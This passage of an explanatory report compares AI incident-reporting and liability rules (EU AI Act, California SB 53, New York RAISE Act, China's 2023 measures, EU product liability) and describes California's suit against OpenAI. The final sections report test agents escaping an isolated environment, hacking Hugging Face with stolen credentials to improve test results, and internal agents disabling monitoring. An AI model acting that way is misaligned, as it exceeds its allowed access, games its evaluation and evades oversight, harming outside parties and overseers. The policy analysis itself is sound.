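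The Act may also discourage some repairs. A high-risk system put on the market before the postponed rules begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. A company with an old hiring program could avoid the new duties by leaving it largely unchanged, even if a substantial redesign would fix a known flaw. Regulators could reduce this incentive by making clear that a safety repair doesn't count as a significant change.

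### California, New York and the deadlines compared

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

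The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of a model. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The GPT-4o update, Claude's quality faults and Grok's images don't clearly fit any of these categories, though they affected far more people than most incidents that would fit.

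New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 1, 2027, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

China's rules are closer to a general duty to repair. According to the Future of Life Institute, measures from 2023 require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident to the authorities. Unlawful content includes material the government bans for political reasons, so the duty protects the state as well as users.

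| Rule | Trigger | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, correcting high-risk systems | Provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules | Distributors and business users, plus authorities if it poses a risk | Immediately | Begins December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, incidents in high-risk systems | Serious incident | Authority in the country where it occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread violation | Formally in force, but the definition of high-risk is postponed |
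| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the voluntary code | In force |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| SB 53, imminent danger | Risk of death or serious injury from such an incident | Law enforcement or public safety agency | 24 hours | In force |
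| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Begins January 1, 2027 |
| China's 2023 measures | Unlawful AI-generated content | Relevant authorities | Promptly | In force |

Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred. A developer with 30,000 unsorted cases may not know for months that one of them had to be reported. A short deadline is therefore much less useful unless the company must also look for incidents and sort them promptly. None of the EU or US reporting rules in the table requires a developer to warn every user who may have received a harmful answer.

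### Liability for a bad update, or a missing one

New EU product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Each EU country has to write the rules into its own law.

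Under these rules, a company can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defense if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer could therefore be liable for introducing a dangerous error in a repair or for leaving one unrepaired. Releasing a better version later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

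A person harmed by a downstream product may be able to claim against both the company that made it and the developer of a defective model inside it. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. This could matter a great deal in AI cases, because the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so a programmer who lost a week's work because of a fault in Claude Code would need another legal basis for a claim. It is also unclear how courts will treat bad advice from a chatbot. The directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, but a chatbot's answer comes from software that may be defective.

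The start date is less clear for a service that changes every few weeks. Under the preamble, a substantially modified product counts as new from the date of the modification. A large update released after December 9 could therefore bring an older chatbot under the new rules, while a small correction might not.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident that began in a test, not in ChatGPT or any other customer product. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software weakness. Mills reports that hundreds of agents had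 coordinated the attack on a message board to improve their results on the test, which involved an unreleased model.

OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the model's safeguards to learn what it could do. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environment. OpenAI needed stronger isolation, someone watching the test who could stop it, and a way to alert an outside company under attack, since rolling back a live product would not have helped Hugging Face.

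In the suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers the public. He asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security.

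OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. OpenAI's precautions could still have been inadequate even if other labs have the same problem, and the court has not yet tested either side's account.

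Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Boone reports that the suit cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency. If courts punish companies mainly for what they admit, other companies may publish less. A court could avoid this by giving credit for prompt disclosure while still holding the company responsible for the harm, and by treating concealment more severely than an honest report of a failure.
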